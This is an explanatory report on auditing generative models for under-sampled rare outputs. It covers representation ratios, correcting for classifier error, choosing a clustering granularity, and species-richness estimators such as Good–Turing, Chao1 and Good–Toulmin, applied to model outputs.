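# Measuring whether generative models under-sample rare but legitimate outputs

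## What does it mean for a generative model to under-sample something?

A generative model is a program that learns from a large collection of examples and produces new text, images or video in response to a prompt. ChatGPT and Claude use generative models to produce text, and Stable Diffusion produces images. If someone types "a doctor" into an image generator a hundred times, they will get a hundred different pictures, because the program starts each one from new random noise. Some of the doctors will be women, some will be old, and a few may use a wheelchair. A model under-samples a kind of output when it produces that kind less often than a stated standard requires. This can happen even when every picture is good.

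People who look at one output at a time may never notice under-sampling. It matters across many outputs, such as when a survey researcher has a language model answer as thousands of imaginary respondents, or when millions of readers get their short stories from the same few systems.

### One prompt, many outputs

For a fixed prompt and settings, a model gives each possible output some probability, and these probabilities together are its output distribution. *RAIGen* (Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this for image models. The image is a function of the prompt *c* and random noise, so as the noise varies, each value *a* of an attribute appears with probability P(*a* | *c*). An attribute is a feature that the prompt leaves open, such as a doctor's gender. In a language model, the randomness comes from choosing each token (a word or a piece of one). The model computes a probability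 for every possible next token, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the text is complete.

An observer can learn almost nothing about P(*a* | *c*) from a single output. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) prompted each of six leading language models 30 times to create a chief executive in the United States. An invented executive has no true gender for the model to get wrong, so in their words "no single generation is an error". But across the 30 outputs, between 77% and 100% of the executives were women, depending on the model. The same problem appears in fiction. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models and found that 11 words, including the names Elias and Mara and the trade of clockmaker, turned up in 88.3% of them. Nothing is wrong with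 any one story about Elias in a lighthouse, so a reader would have to read a few hundred stories to see the problem.

### Training stages and sampling settings

Two things shape the output distribution for a given prompt: how the developer trained the model, and how the software draws from it afterwards.

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, has the best-documented training sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it stage by stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary documents, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages on selected documents then produce the base model. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example replies to requests. Preference training uses pairs of replies, one marked as better, and shifts the model's probability towards the better one. In reinforcement learning,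 the model writes its own replies, and a scoring rule, such as an automatic check of a mathematical answer, rewards the good ones. This report uses "fine-tuning" for all training after the base model, which much of the literature calls post-training.

Temperature and top-p are settings that affect how tokens are drawn from a model. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, the software draws that token with probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. *T* = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a lower *T* favours the most likely tokens, and *T* = 0 by convention means always taking the top one. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p* and discards the rest. Both settings can reduce or remove rare outputs, so a measured share is hard to interpret without knowing the settings used.

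Outsiders cannot choose these two settings for some current commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both parameters from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra always uses reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request changes either value from its default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that version 1.0 of its Python software dropped both parameters. An outside audit of these models therefore measures the distribution that customers get, but cannot separate the effect of the settings from that of training.

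### The representation ratio

Suppose that 2% of people have some visible trait, and that the trait appears in 0.2% of a model's pictures of people. The representation ratio divides the second share by the first:

representation ratio = share of the outputs ÷ share in the reference distribution = 0.2% ÷ 2% = 0.1

A generative model under-samples a kind of output when that kind makes up a smaller share of the model's outputs than of the reference distribution, which is whatever outside set of shares the auditor compares with. Dividing the model's share by the reference share gives a ratio, where 1 means parity and anything below 1 means under-sampling. For example, if the reference is the population and 2% of people have a trait, but only 0.2% of the people in a model's pictures have it, the ratio is 0.1. A thousand pictures of one person each would then be expected to show about 2 people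 with the trait instead of 20. Since shares add up to 100%, a shortfall in one kind implies a surplus somewhere else.

The ratio depends as much on the reference as on the model. In the experiment with invented executives, men made up at most 23% of the outputs. Men hold 67% of actual chief executive posts in the United States, which gives a ratio of 0.34 or lower. Measured against the resident population, which is about half male, the same outputs give a ratio of up to 0.46. Both ratios are below 1, so the model under-samples men by either reference. But a model that made 40% of its executives women would over-sample women relative to real chief executives, 33% of whom are women (a ratio of 1.2), and under-sample them relative to residents, 49.8% of whom are women (0.8).

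Zheng and colleagues distinguish a reference from a target. A reference records what some population looks like, and a target is a reference that someone has chosen, for stated reasons, as what the outputs should follow. Three candidate targets recur in the literature: how often each kind occurs in the world, whatever the user's request calls for, and equal shares for every category.

### Why a kind may be missing from a sample

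Now suppose an auditor generates 100 pictures and finds nobody with the 2% trait. The model may produce it at the right rate, and the auditor was unlucky. It may produce the trait too rarely. Or it may practically never produce it. The chance of seeing no example in *n* independent outputs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, where *q* is the kind's true share of the output distribution, and small samples do a poor job of telling the cases apart:

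| True share of outputs | No example in 100 | No example in 1,000 | No example in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (parity with the world) | 13% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 0.2% (too rare) | 82% | 14% | below 0.01% |
| one in a million (practically never) | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

A thousand outputs all but rule out bad luck. Separating "too rare" from "practically never" takes several thousand, or a different kind of test.

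One such test is to ask for the missing thing explicitly. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) scores image models on whether they show an attribute when the prompt leaves it open and whether they can show it when the prompt names it. An older diffusion model, LDM2.1, rarely varied the colour of refrigerators by default but coloured them well on request, which suggests a low default rate rather than an inability. The test is imperfect, since the same study found attributes that appear under a generic prompt but rarely when requested. Success on request also doesn't reveal the default rate. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) gives the example of a pedestrian who may wait, cross behind a car or step in front of it. A video generator can render the pedestrian stepping in front of the car on command without giving that event a reliable probability.

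Drawing more samples reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a model that produces outcomes in the wrong proportions. In *PAWBENCH*, Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) had eleven video generators continue the same opening image 50 times per scene. The correct probabilities are known for half of the 50 scenes, such as a coin toss. For the other half, such as a bottle flip, only the possible endings are known. When they increased the number of videos per scene from 1 to 100, the models covered more of the possible endings, but the error in the proportions barely changed.

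### Rare outputs worth keeping

In discussions of under-sampling, an output is legitimate if it satisfies the prompt and shows something that is correct or could be correct. A picture of a doctor with three arms is rare but not legitimate, so training that removes such pictures improves the output distribution even though it narrows it.

When answers can be marked right or wrong, we can measure how much of a model's lost variety comes from giving fewer wrong answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, generated 16 answers per question from Olmo 3 models before and after fine-tuning. They measured how much the answers differed in meaning, first among all answers and then among only the correct ones. On IFEval, a test of following format instructions, 83.4% of the lost variety was still missing among correct answers, so most of the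 loss was in legitimate variety. The figure was 57–64% on mathematics problems. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, it was under 10%, so by this measure most of the lost variety came from writing fewer wrong programs.

A prompt like "a doctor" doesn't come with a list of correct outputs, so auditors have to define in advance which outputs count as legitimate. They also need to count the outputs they can't classify separately. Pu and colleagues exclude unreadable videos from the proportions and report how many there were, because a garbled coin toss is neither heads nor tails, and counting it as a third outcome would make a bad model look varied.

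Overall variety is a poor guide to which kinds of output a model under-samples. If a population divides 70, 20, 8 and 2% among four kinds, and a model's outputs divide 70, 20, 2 and 8%, any index of variety that ignores the names of the kinds gives both the same score, even though the third kind has a representation ratio of 0.25. A model can also fall into stock phrasing and lose a great deal of variety without changing the mix of men and women in its stories. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures can detect that a distribution has narrowed but cannot identify which perspectives are missing.

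### Base model, fine-tuned model and world

Many researchers suspect fine-tuning of causing the shortfalls. Testing the suspicion takes three distributions: the base model's, the fine-tuned model's and the world's. A study of fiction shows what goes wrong with only two. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, cut off published short stories partway and had Olmo models from successive training stages continue them. A classifier then labelled the dominant emotion of each sentence. For stories from *The New Yorker* the approximate shares were:

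| Emotion | Base model | Human authors | After the last training stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 47% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 33% | 21% | 13% |
| Neutral | 13% | 29% | 45% |

Comparing only the two models shows that fine-tuning removed five sixths of the conflict, but not that about two thirds of that drop was excess over the level in the human stories. Comparing only the finished model with the human stories gives a representation ratio of 0.38, which a reader might well blame on the pretraining data, even though the base model produced more conflict than the human authors did. Comparing only the base model with the human stories leaves out the finished model, which is the one people use.

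Even with all three, the conclusion can depend on whether shares are compared in percentage points or as ratios. Li and colleagues write that fine-tuning left each of these shares farther from the human level than it was in the base model. Their rounded figures for conflict support this as ratios, since the share went from 2.4 times the human share to 0.38 times it. In percentage points, however, it moved closer, from 27 points above the human share to 12.5 below. The comparison between the base model and the first fine-tuned model also mixes two changes, because the base model received only the story, while the later models were also instructed to continue it.

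Survey answers show a similar pattern. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave language models short descriptions of real respondents to the World Values Survey in twelve countries and had the models predict their answers. The ratio of the predictions' spread to the human spread was 1.22 for the base model Llama 3.1 70B and 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning. The base model's predictions were too varied and the fine-tuned model's were much too uniform, and this time the fine-tuned model was clearly farther from the human spread. A broader comparison, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like (2026)*, found that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every pair it tested, although the average differences were small.

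A base model can also under-sample some kinds of output, because it learns the distribution of its training documents, which has its own gaps. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) argues that a model trained on Wikipedia, which has a surplus of articles about men, models Wikipedia rather than the world. Teotia and colleagues, who had access to one image model's training images, found a correlation of 0.85 between the variety of attributes in those images and the variety in the model's default outputs. A kind of output can therefore be under-represented before fine-tuning, which may then worsen the shortfall, leave it unchanged or correct it.

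Which of these happens has to be measured for each kind of output and each model, and often nobody outside the developer can do so. Researchers often study Olmo 3 because the Allen Institute released a checkpoint from every training stage. Qwen 3 32B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, has no public base model, so outsiders can compare its outputs with real-world data but cannot trace a shortfall to the stage that produced it.

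## How are outputs sorted into kinds that can be counted?

No two pictures of a doctor match pixel for pixel, and long stories seldom match word for word, so someone has to decide which differences matter before counting kinds of output. *The Rest is Silence* (Moss, Hajič and colleagues, 2025) applies species-counting methods from ecology to music catalogues, and calls the choice of what to treat as a species a crucial step. The study treated each composer as a species in a database of musical sources, and each chant as a species in a database of Gregorian chant. It also had to define a single sighting. A chant that appears three times in one manuscript counted once, because heavy use in one church doesn't make the chant more likely to appear in another. Similarly, an auditor who wants to know how many of a language model's stories have lighthouses should count each such story once, even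 if it mentions a lighthouse nine times.

### Labels and clusters

An auditor can label each output using a list of kinds fixed in advance, or cluster similar outputs and count each cluster as a kind. Comparing outputs with a reference distribution, such as a census, requires labels because both must use the same categories. Clustering suits questions that have no existing list of kinds, such as how many different plots a model writes.

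Labels can come from people, a trained classifier or an outside catalogue, though most outputs have no such catalogue. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, had language models name theorems and diseases thousands of times. Two theorem names counted as the same if one web page confirmed both, and two disease names if they had the same identifier in a medical database. "Pythagorean theorem" and "theorem of Pythagoras" therefore counted as one theorem without anyone judging how similar the names were.

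The simplest way to form clusters is by embedding distance. A program turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and two texts count as the same kind if the distance between them is below a threshold. Li and colleagues used this method to group invented dream jobs. They set the threshold at the median distance between a response and its ten nearest neighbours, pooled over nine models, so adding or dropping a model could change which responses counted as the same job.

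Mutual entailment is a stricter test, which counts two texts as the same kind only if each entails the other. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The museum opened in Oslo in 1950" entails "The museum opened in 1950", but not the reverse, so these are two kinds. True paraphrases entail each other, so they count as one. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used this test to sort factual claims from 27 models. Their program takes claims one at a time, compares each with the claims whose embeddings are closest, and adds it to a cluster if it and at least one member entail each other. A further step breaks up the larger clusters. A language model judge rated the results 4.17 out of 5 and found that 13.8% of the left-out claims it examined belonged in the cluster.

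If an output can join a cluster by matching just one member, errors can chain together. A thousand outputs make 499,500 pairs. If a program wrongly called a random 1% of them the same, it would create about 5,000 false links, or ten per output, which is enough to join nearly everything into one cluster. Something similar happened with computer code in *Functional Entropy* (2026), where entailment put almost all of the programs written for a task into a single cluster. A language model separated them by judging whether two programs do the same thing. When the researchers ran the programs on test inputs, over 93% of the clusters held only programs that behaved alike. This check could catch wrong merges but not wrong splits, because two programs that agree on every test may still differ on some other input.

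The reliability of these judgments depends on the material. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an accuracy of about 94% for short factual answers. The most common mistake there is splitting long-winded refusals into separate clusters. Open-ended writing is harder to judge. The classifier built for *NoveltyBench* (2025), a test of variety in language models, agreed with human labels on 71 of 100 pairs. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) measured 79% for the same classifier, 78% for a retrained version and lower figures for the general-purpose models GPT-4o and o1-mini. With 100 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about four points. People don't agree with each other very well either. For *GENIE* (2026), annotators judged the similarity of 3,000 pairs of answers, and their agreement had a Krippendorff's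 alpha of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### How fine should the kinds be?

Even with perfect judgments, the auditor must still choose how finely to divide outputs into kinds, and this choice can decide whether a model's repertoire seems limited or endless. Spangher, Ho and colleagues demonstrate this most clearly in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, an October 2026 study of how well language models can put concepts into words. They collected short instructions, such as "no filler words", that improve a model's performance when added to a prompt. For each of five benchmarks, they drew three batches of 60 instructions from a language model and asked how many different ones remained to be found.

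They sorted the instructions by word overlap, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of different words across both. For example, "use short sentences" and "write in short sentences" share two of five different words, so their index is 0.4. They count as two kinds under a fine rule that merges texts at 0.5 or above, but as one kind under a coarse rule that merges texts at 0.25 or above.

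With the fine rule, nearly every instruction counted as its own kind, so almost every draw added a new kind and the supply looked unbounded. With the coarse rule, the same data gave finite estimates of about 191 kinds for HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, and about 550 for IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions. Spangher and colleagues conclude that whether the supply runs out depends on the granularity of the rule, not on the task.

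The finite estimates are also unreliable. Sorting by word overlap counts paraphrases as separate kinds if they use different words, which inflates the count. For another benchmark, HotpotQA, the estimate was 337 with all three batches, but it ranged from 159 to 498 when the researchers left out one batch at a time. A total therefore means little without the rule that defined the kinds. Researchers can still compare two models if they apply the same rule to both, preferably one chosen before anyone has seen the results. The comparison is also worth repeating with a coarser rule.

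### Classifier error and rare attributes

Audits with thousands of outputs usually rely on a classifier for the labelling. Its sensitivity is the share of outputs with the attribute that it flags, and its specificity is the share of outputs without the attribute that it leaves unflagged. Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs have some attribute, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%. For 10,000 outputs the expected counts are:

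| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Lacks the attribute | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 392 | 9,608 | 10,000 |

The observed share is 3.9%, almost four times the true share, and three quarters of the flagged outputs are false alarms. If the attribute's share in the reference distribution is 4%, the representation ratio appears to be 0.98 when it is really 0.25, so the classifier's errors hide a severe shortfall. A model that never produced the attribute would still have an observed share of 3%.

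Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that raw counts run too high when the true share is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low when it is above. In this example the crossover is at 37.5%, so the classifier overcounts every rare attribute. They recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

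true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.0392 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0092 / 0.92 = 1%, as it should.

In practice, the auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from outputs that people have labelled by hand, and for rare attributes this is the weak point. Let *p* be the observed share among *n* outputs and θ the corrected share. Let *s*₁ be the sensitivity, measured on *m*₁ outputs with the attribute, and *s*₀ the specificity, measured on *m*₀ without it. The variance of θ is approximately

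[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *s*₀(1 − *s*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m*₁] / (*s*₀ + *s*₁ − 1)²

With 10,000 outputs, *m*₀ = 500 and *m*₁ = 100, the corrected share of 1% has a standard error of about 0.85 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from zero to roughly 2.7%. More than 90% of the variance comes from the uncertain specificity, so generating more outputs hardly narrows the interval. Having people check the 392 flagged outputs is more efficient. This leaves the 95 real cases, and dividing 95 by the sensitivity gives a corrected count of 100.

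The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's *J*, is close to zero, because it divides by *J* and so magnifies any error in the numerator. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a language model mark other models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. At 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes about eleven points in the corrected share. Because *J* can differ so much between models, reusing one model's *J* for another is risky. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, a shared calibration gave a confident answer in the wrong direction. An auditor who compares a base model with its fine-tuned version should hand-label outputs from both.

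The formula also gives a negative share when the observed share is smaller than the false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to count how often two reviews of a scientific paper raised similar points, sets negative results to zero. Its classifier had a specificity of 96.8%, based on three errors in 94 pairs. A corrected zero means only that there were no more flagged cases than expected false alarms, so the model may still produce the output in question.

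Classifier errors matter for common attributes too. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, paid people to label about 9,000 generated faces from each of two image models. A gender classifier with about 97% accuracy still gave a gender share that was off by 4.98% of its true value. Some earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of 0.3 to 2.4%, smaller than that error. Classifiers are less accurate on combinations of attributes. In *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2021), accuracy was 98% for gender alone and 66% for gender, black hair, smiling and a fringe together, so the rarest combinations also tend to have the worst labels.

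### What a picture can show

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) audits 3,200 images from two commercial generators. It describes subjects as female-presenting or male-presenting because a person in a generated picture has no identity apart from what the picture shows. It measures skin tone on established colour scales rather than race, partly because racial categories depend on social convention and researchers apply them inconsistently. Lighting, camera and background can shift the apparent tone by more than one step on the ten-step Monk skin tone scale, so the audit first corrects the colours and isolates the skin of the face.

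Labels on generated images record how people appear, while a census mostly records what people say about themselves. Dividing the labelled share by the census share therefore compares two different things, and the mismatch is worst for attributes that are seldom visible. Many disabilities are invisible, so even a representative set of photographs would appear to under-sample disabled people. A fairer reference would be the share of real photographs that the same labellers or classifier would put in the category. Text has less of this problem when a story states that a character is deaf, but stories usually leave most such attributes unstated.

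Some outputs can't be labelled, for example because the face is turned away or the model refused the request. If an auditor drops them, the remaining shares are right only if the dropped outputs have the same mix as the rest. For a rare kind, the result can depend more on this assumption than on the data. Suppose that out of 1,000 pictures, 2 show a trait and 30 can't be classified. Dropping the 30 gives a share of 0.21%, but the true share could be anywhere from 0.2% (none of the 30 has the trait) to 3.2% (all of them do). An auditor can easily report both limits. Refusals should have their own label, since a clustering program may otherwise split them into dozens of apparent kinds.

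### Nonsense and false singletons

Mistakes in the outputs themselves also inflate the number of kinds, because they tend to differ from one another. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) explains that correct programs behave alike however they are written, and so fall into one group, while faulty programs scatter over many small groups. An invented theorem or a garbled name likewise tends to appear once and look like a rare kind. These false singletons also inflate estimates of how many kinds remain unseen, because the main estimators, including Chao1, infer that number from the kinds seen once or twice.

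One remedy is to check validity before counting. Li and colleagues discarded any theorem that they couldn't find on Wikipedia or in two mathematical databases. Their estimates depended heavily on which items counted as valid. When only items with "theorem" in the name counted, they estimated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could produce 1,706 and the 3-billion-parameter version 1,331. When lemmas, laws, formulas and the like also counted, the estimates were nearly equal, at 2,645 and 2,640. Looking theorems up also introduces a bias, because real but obscure ones are the most likely to be missing from the databases. For open-ended prompts such as dream jobs, Li and colleagues accepted any fluent answer.

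Microbial ecologists have dealt with false singletons for years. They identify bacteria by reading stretches of DNA, and a misread stretch can look like a new species. Allen, Bayles and colleagues (2016), in *Pipeline for amplifying and analyzing amplicons of the V1–V3 region*, tested the problem on an artificial community that should have yielded exactly 20 kinds. They sequenced it twelve times and found, on average:

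| Sequences kept | Kinds observed | Chao estimate of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 734 | 21,676 |
| Without those seen once across all samples | 28 | 41 |
| Without those seen once or twice | 22 | 23 |

Deleting the singletons worked well here because the community had no rare members by design, but elsewhere it can remove real ones. In *Divergence thresholds and divergent biodiversity estimates*, a study of zooplankton, keeping the singletons split some known species into several, but in a few cases it also revealed species the researchers would otherwise have missed. Common software packages differ in how they treat singletons. DADA2 removes them and DEBLUR keeps them, according to *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics*. Deletion is a poor default for studying under-sampling because it can remove the rare kinds the study is meant to count.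 Comparing replicates is a gentler way to filter out errors. *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (2016) separates sequences seen once across all replicates, which may well be errors, from those seen once in each of several replicates, which are harder to dismiss. An auditor can make the same distinction by generating outputs in several independent batches.

Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, replace the singleton count instead of deleting it. If *f*₂, *f*₃ and *f*₄ are the numbers of kinds seen two, three and four times, they estimate the true number of singletons as

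2*f*₂²/(3*f*₃) + 2*f*₂ [*f*₂/(3*f*₃) − *f*₃/(4*f*₄)]

In a sample of viruses from pig faeces, 605 kinds were seen twice, 129 three times and 41 four times. From these counts the formula estimates 2,831 singletons, where the raw data had 8,025, and the Chao1 estimate of all kinds falls from 62,057 to 10,261. The paper's simulations also suggest a simple warning sign of errors, which is a singleton count that keeps rising as the sample grows. With clean data the count eventually falls, because second sightings turn singletons into doubletons, but it kept rising when one sequence in ten was misread as a new species.

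The method assumes that kinds seen two, three or four times are real. That is reasonable for DNA sequencing, where errors are more or less random, but a language model can produce the same false theorem twice, and a clustering program can split the same paraphrase the same way every time. Neither the formula nor extra batches will catch a repeated error, so an auditor also has to read a sample of the kinds seen twice.

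## How can a sample reveal the kinds it has missed?

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) uses a later formula to estimate 75 new species: 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75.

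An auditor with a sample of generated outputs is in Corbet's position. The auditor may want to know how likely the next output is to be a new kind, how many kinds the model can produce in all, or how many new kinds another batch would contain. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, warns that people confuse the last two. A model may be able to produce thousands of kinds that will not appear in the next thousand outputs.

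One invented sample will serve for all the calculations below. A language model names an occupation for the hero of a story 200 times, and the answers fall into 60 kinds:

| Times seen | Number of occupations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 17 and 20 | 1 each |

### The chance that the next output is new

The standard estimate of this chance is *f*₁/*n*, the number of singletons divided by the sample size. Here it is 30/200, or 15%. This is the estimated missing mass, so the sample coverage is about 85%. The formula comes from Good's *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), which credits the idea to Alan Turing. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) reports that Turing developed it while working on the Enigma code and gave Good a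 simple demonstration, which Good later forgot.

A simple argument supports the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose a model generates 201 outputs and we hide one at random. The hidden output's kind is missing from the other 200 exactly when it is a singleton, meaning the only output of its kind among the 201. The chance of that is the expected number of singletons divided by 201. Because the outputs are independent draws from one distribution, this is also the chance that the next output after a sample of 200 will be of a new kind.

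The algebra is short. A kind with probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* + 1 outputs with probability (*n* + 1)*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Summing over all kinds gives

expected singletons in *n* + 1 outputs ÷ (*n* + 1) = Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The right-hand side is the expected missing mass after *n* outputs, since (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that a kind has not appeared and *p* is the share it would then add to the missing mass. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting, states this identity and points out that an auditor with only *n* outputs gets an estimate that matches, on average, the missing mass after *n* − 1. The estimate therefore tends to be slightly too high, and for a single output it is always 100%. The argument holds however many kinds exist and however common they are. In simulations with 100 kinds, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate followed the true missing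 mass closely, whether the kinds were equally common or very unequal.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that replacing one output can change the estimate by at most 2/*n*, which is one percentage point here. Chang and colleagues' standard error is √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)/*n*, or about 3.5 points, so a 95% interval for the missing mass runs from 8% to 22%. If √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂) is below 2, they instead use an interval based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. For 200 outputs with no singletons, that interval runs from 0 to 1.8%, so the sample may have missed rare kinds even when every kind in it repeats.

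A small missing mass can also contain many kinds. In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Efron and Thisted (1976) studied Shakespeare's known writings, which contain 884,647 words, 31,534 of them different. He used 14,376 of these only once, so the missing mass is about 1.6%. Efron and Thisted nevertheless concluded that he knew at least 35,000 words he never used.

### A lower bound on the number of kinds

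The ecological statistician Anne Chao published the best-known estimator of richness, now called Chao1, in 1984. With *S* for the number of kinds seen, Moss and colleagues give it as

estimated richness = *S* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂)

For the story heroes, the estimate is 60 + 30²/(2 × 10) = 105, so the model can probably produce at least 45 occupations that are missing from the sample.

The formula follows from assuming that every rare kind has the same expected number of appearances, λ, in a sample of this size. Under the Poisson distribution, the numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Doubling *f*₂ and dividing by *f*₁ therefore gives an estimate of λ, here 20/30 = 2/3. Dividing *f*₁ by that value gives the estimated number of unseen kinds, 30 ÷ (2/3) = 45.

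Real kinds differ in rarity, and this can only raise the true number. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ λe^−λ)² ≤ (Σ e^−λ)(Σ λ²e^−λ)

where the sums run over all kinds, each with its own λ. The three sums are the expected values of *f*₁, of the number of unseen kinds, and of 2*f*₂. The number of unseen kinds is therefore at least *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), with equality only when all kinds are equally common.

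The bound holds for expected counts, so the estimate from a particular sample can exceed the true number of kinds. If three of the ten doubletons had each appeared one more time, the estimate would have been 124 instead of 105. Estimators that use more of the counts can give a tighter bound. Chao1 gives a lower bound of about 23,800 for the number of words Shakespeare knew but didn't use, while Efron and Thisted got a lower bound of 35,000 by using the numbers of words that appear up to nine times.

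No method can put an upper bound on the number of missed kinds without further assumptions. Efron and Thisted imagine a million extra words, so rare that all of Shakespeare's works would be expected to contain only one of them. The word counts would look the same whether or not these extra words existed.

"Coverage" has two meanings in this literature. Moss and colleagues use it for the share of kinds seen, which here is at most 60/105, or 57%. The sample coverage of 85% is the total probability of the kinds seen, and it is higher because the 45 missing occupations are rare.

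### Forecasting new kinds

Suppose the auditor will generate *t* times as many outputs again. A kind with λ expected appearances is absent from the first sample with probability e^−λ and turns up in the new batch with probability 1 − e^−λt. Expanding the second factor as a power series and summing over kinds leads to the formula behind the butterfly forecast, which I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin published in 1956:

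expected new kinds = *f*₁*t* − *f*₂*t*² + *f*₃*t*³ − *f*₄*t*⁴ + …

Another 200 outputs correspond to *t* = 1, for which the forecast is 20 new occupations. Efron and Thisted approximate the variance at *t* = 1 by the number of kinds seen, here 60, so the standard error is √60, or about 8. For a second body of Shakespeare as large as the first, they forecast 11,430 new words with a standard error of 178. A separate model of Fisher's gave 11,483 new words.

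The formula breaks down beyond *t* = 1 because the powers of *t* grow too fast. For another 400 outputs (*t* = 2), the only occupation seen 20 times contributes −2²⁰, and the forecast becomes −936,756 new kinds. Stopping the series early doesn't solve the problem, because the forecast then depends on the cutoff.

The usual remedy is to average over many stopping points, because their errors tend to alternate in sign and largely cancel. In Efron and Thisted's version, the stopping point is the number of successes in *k* trials, each with success probability 1/(1 + *t*). This estimator, called the smoothed Good–Turing (or Good–Toulmin) estimator, multiplies the term for kinds seen *i* times by the chance of at least *i* successes, so common kinds have little influence on the estimate.

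For very long forecasts, Eriksson instead assumes that rare kinds follow a power law. The number of kinds then grows as a power of the sample size, with an exponent estimated by *f*₁/*S*, and the forecast is *S*[(1 + *t*)^(*f*₁/*S*) − 1]. Here the exponent is 30/60 = 0.5. The three methods compare as follows, with *k* = 6 for the smoothed version:

| Further outputs | Unsmoothed | Smoothed | Power law |
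|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 20 | 23 | 25 |
| 400 | −936,756 | 38 | 44 |
| 20,000 | about −10⁴⁰ | 92 | 543 |

The choice of forecast hardly matters for samples up to twice the original size. Eriksson proves that, in this range, the unsmoothed formula's worst-case mean squared error is at most twice the best achievable. At a hundred times the original size, the smoothed and power-law forecasts differ by a factor of six, and the 200 outputs cannot show which is closer to the truth.

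Orlitsky and colleagues proved that this limit is general. Smoothed forecasts are reliable for any distribution as long as *t* stays small compared with log *n*, and no estimator can do better across all distributions. They can work well within that range. *Hamlet* has 31,999 words, 4,804 of them different, and a random fifth of the text was enough to estimate the number of different words accurately.

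### Improvements on Good–Turing

Good's paper also estimates the probability of each kind that did appear. A kind seen *r* times gets a probability of about (*r* + 1)*f*ᵣ₊₁/(*f*ᵣ*n*) instead of *r*/*n*. An occupation named once gets 0.33% rather than 0.5%, which allows for the luck that put it in the sample. But no occupation appeared seven times, so the two that appeared six times get a probability of zero. To avoid this, Good recommended smoothing the counts first, if necessary by drawing a curve by hand.

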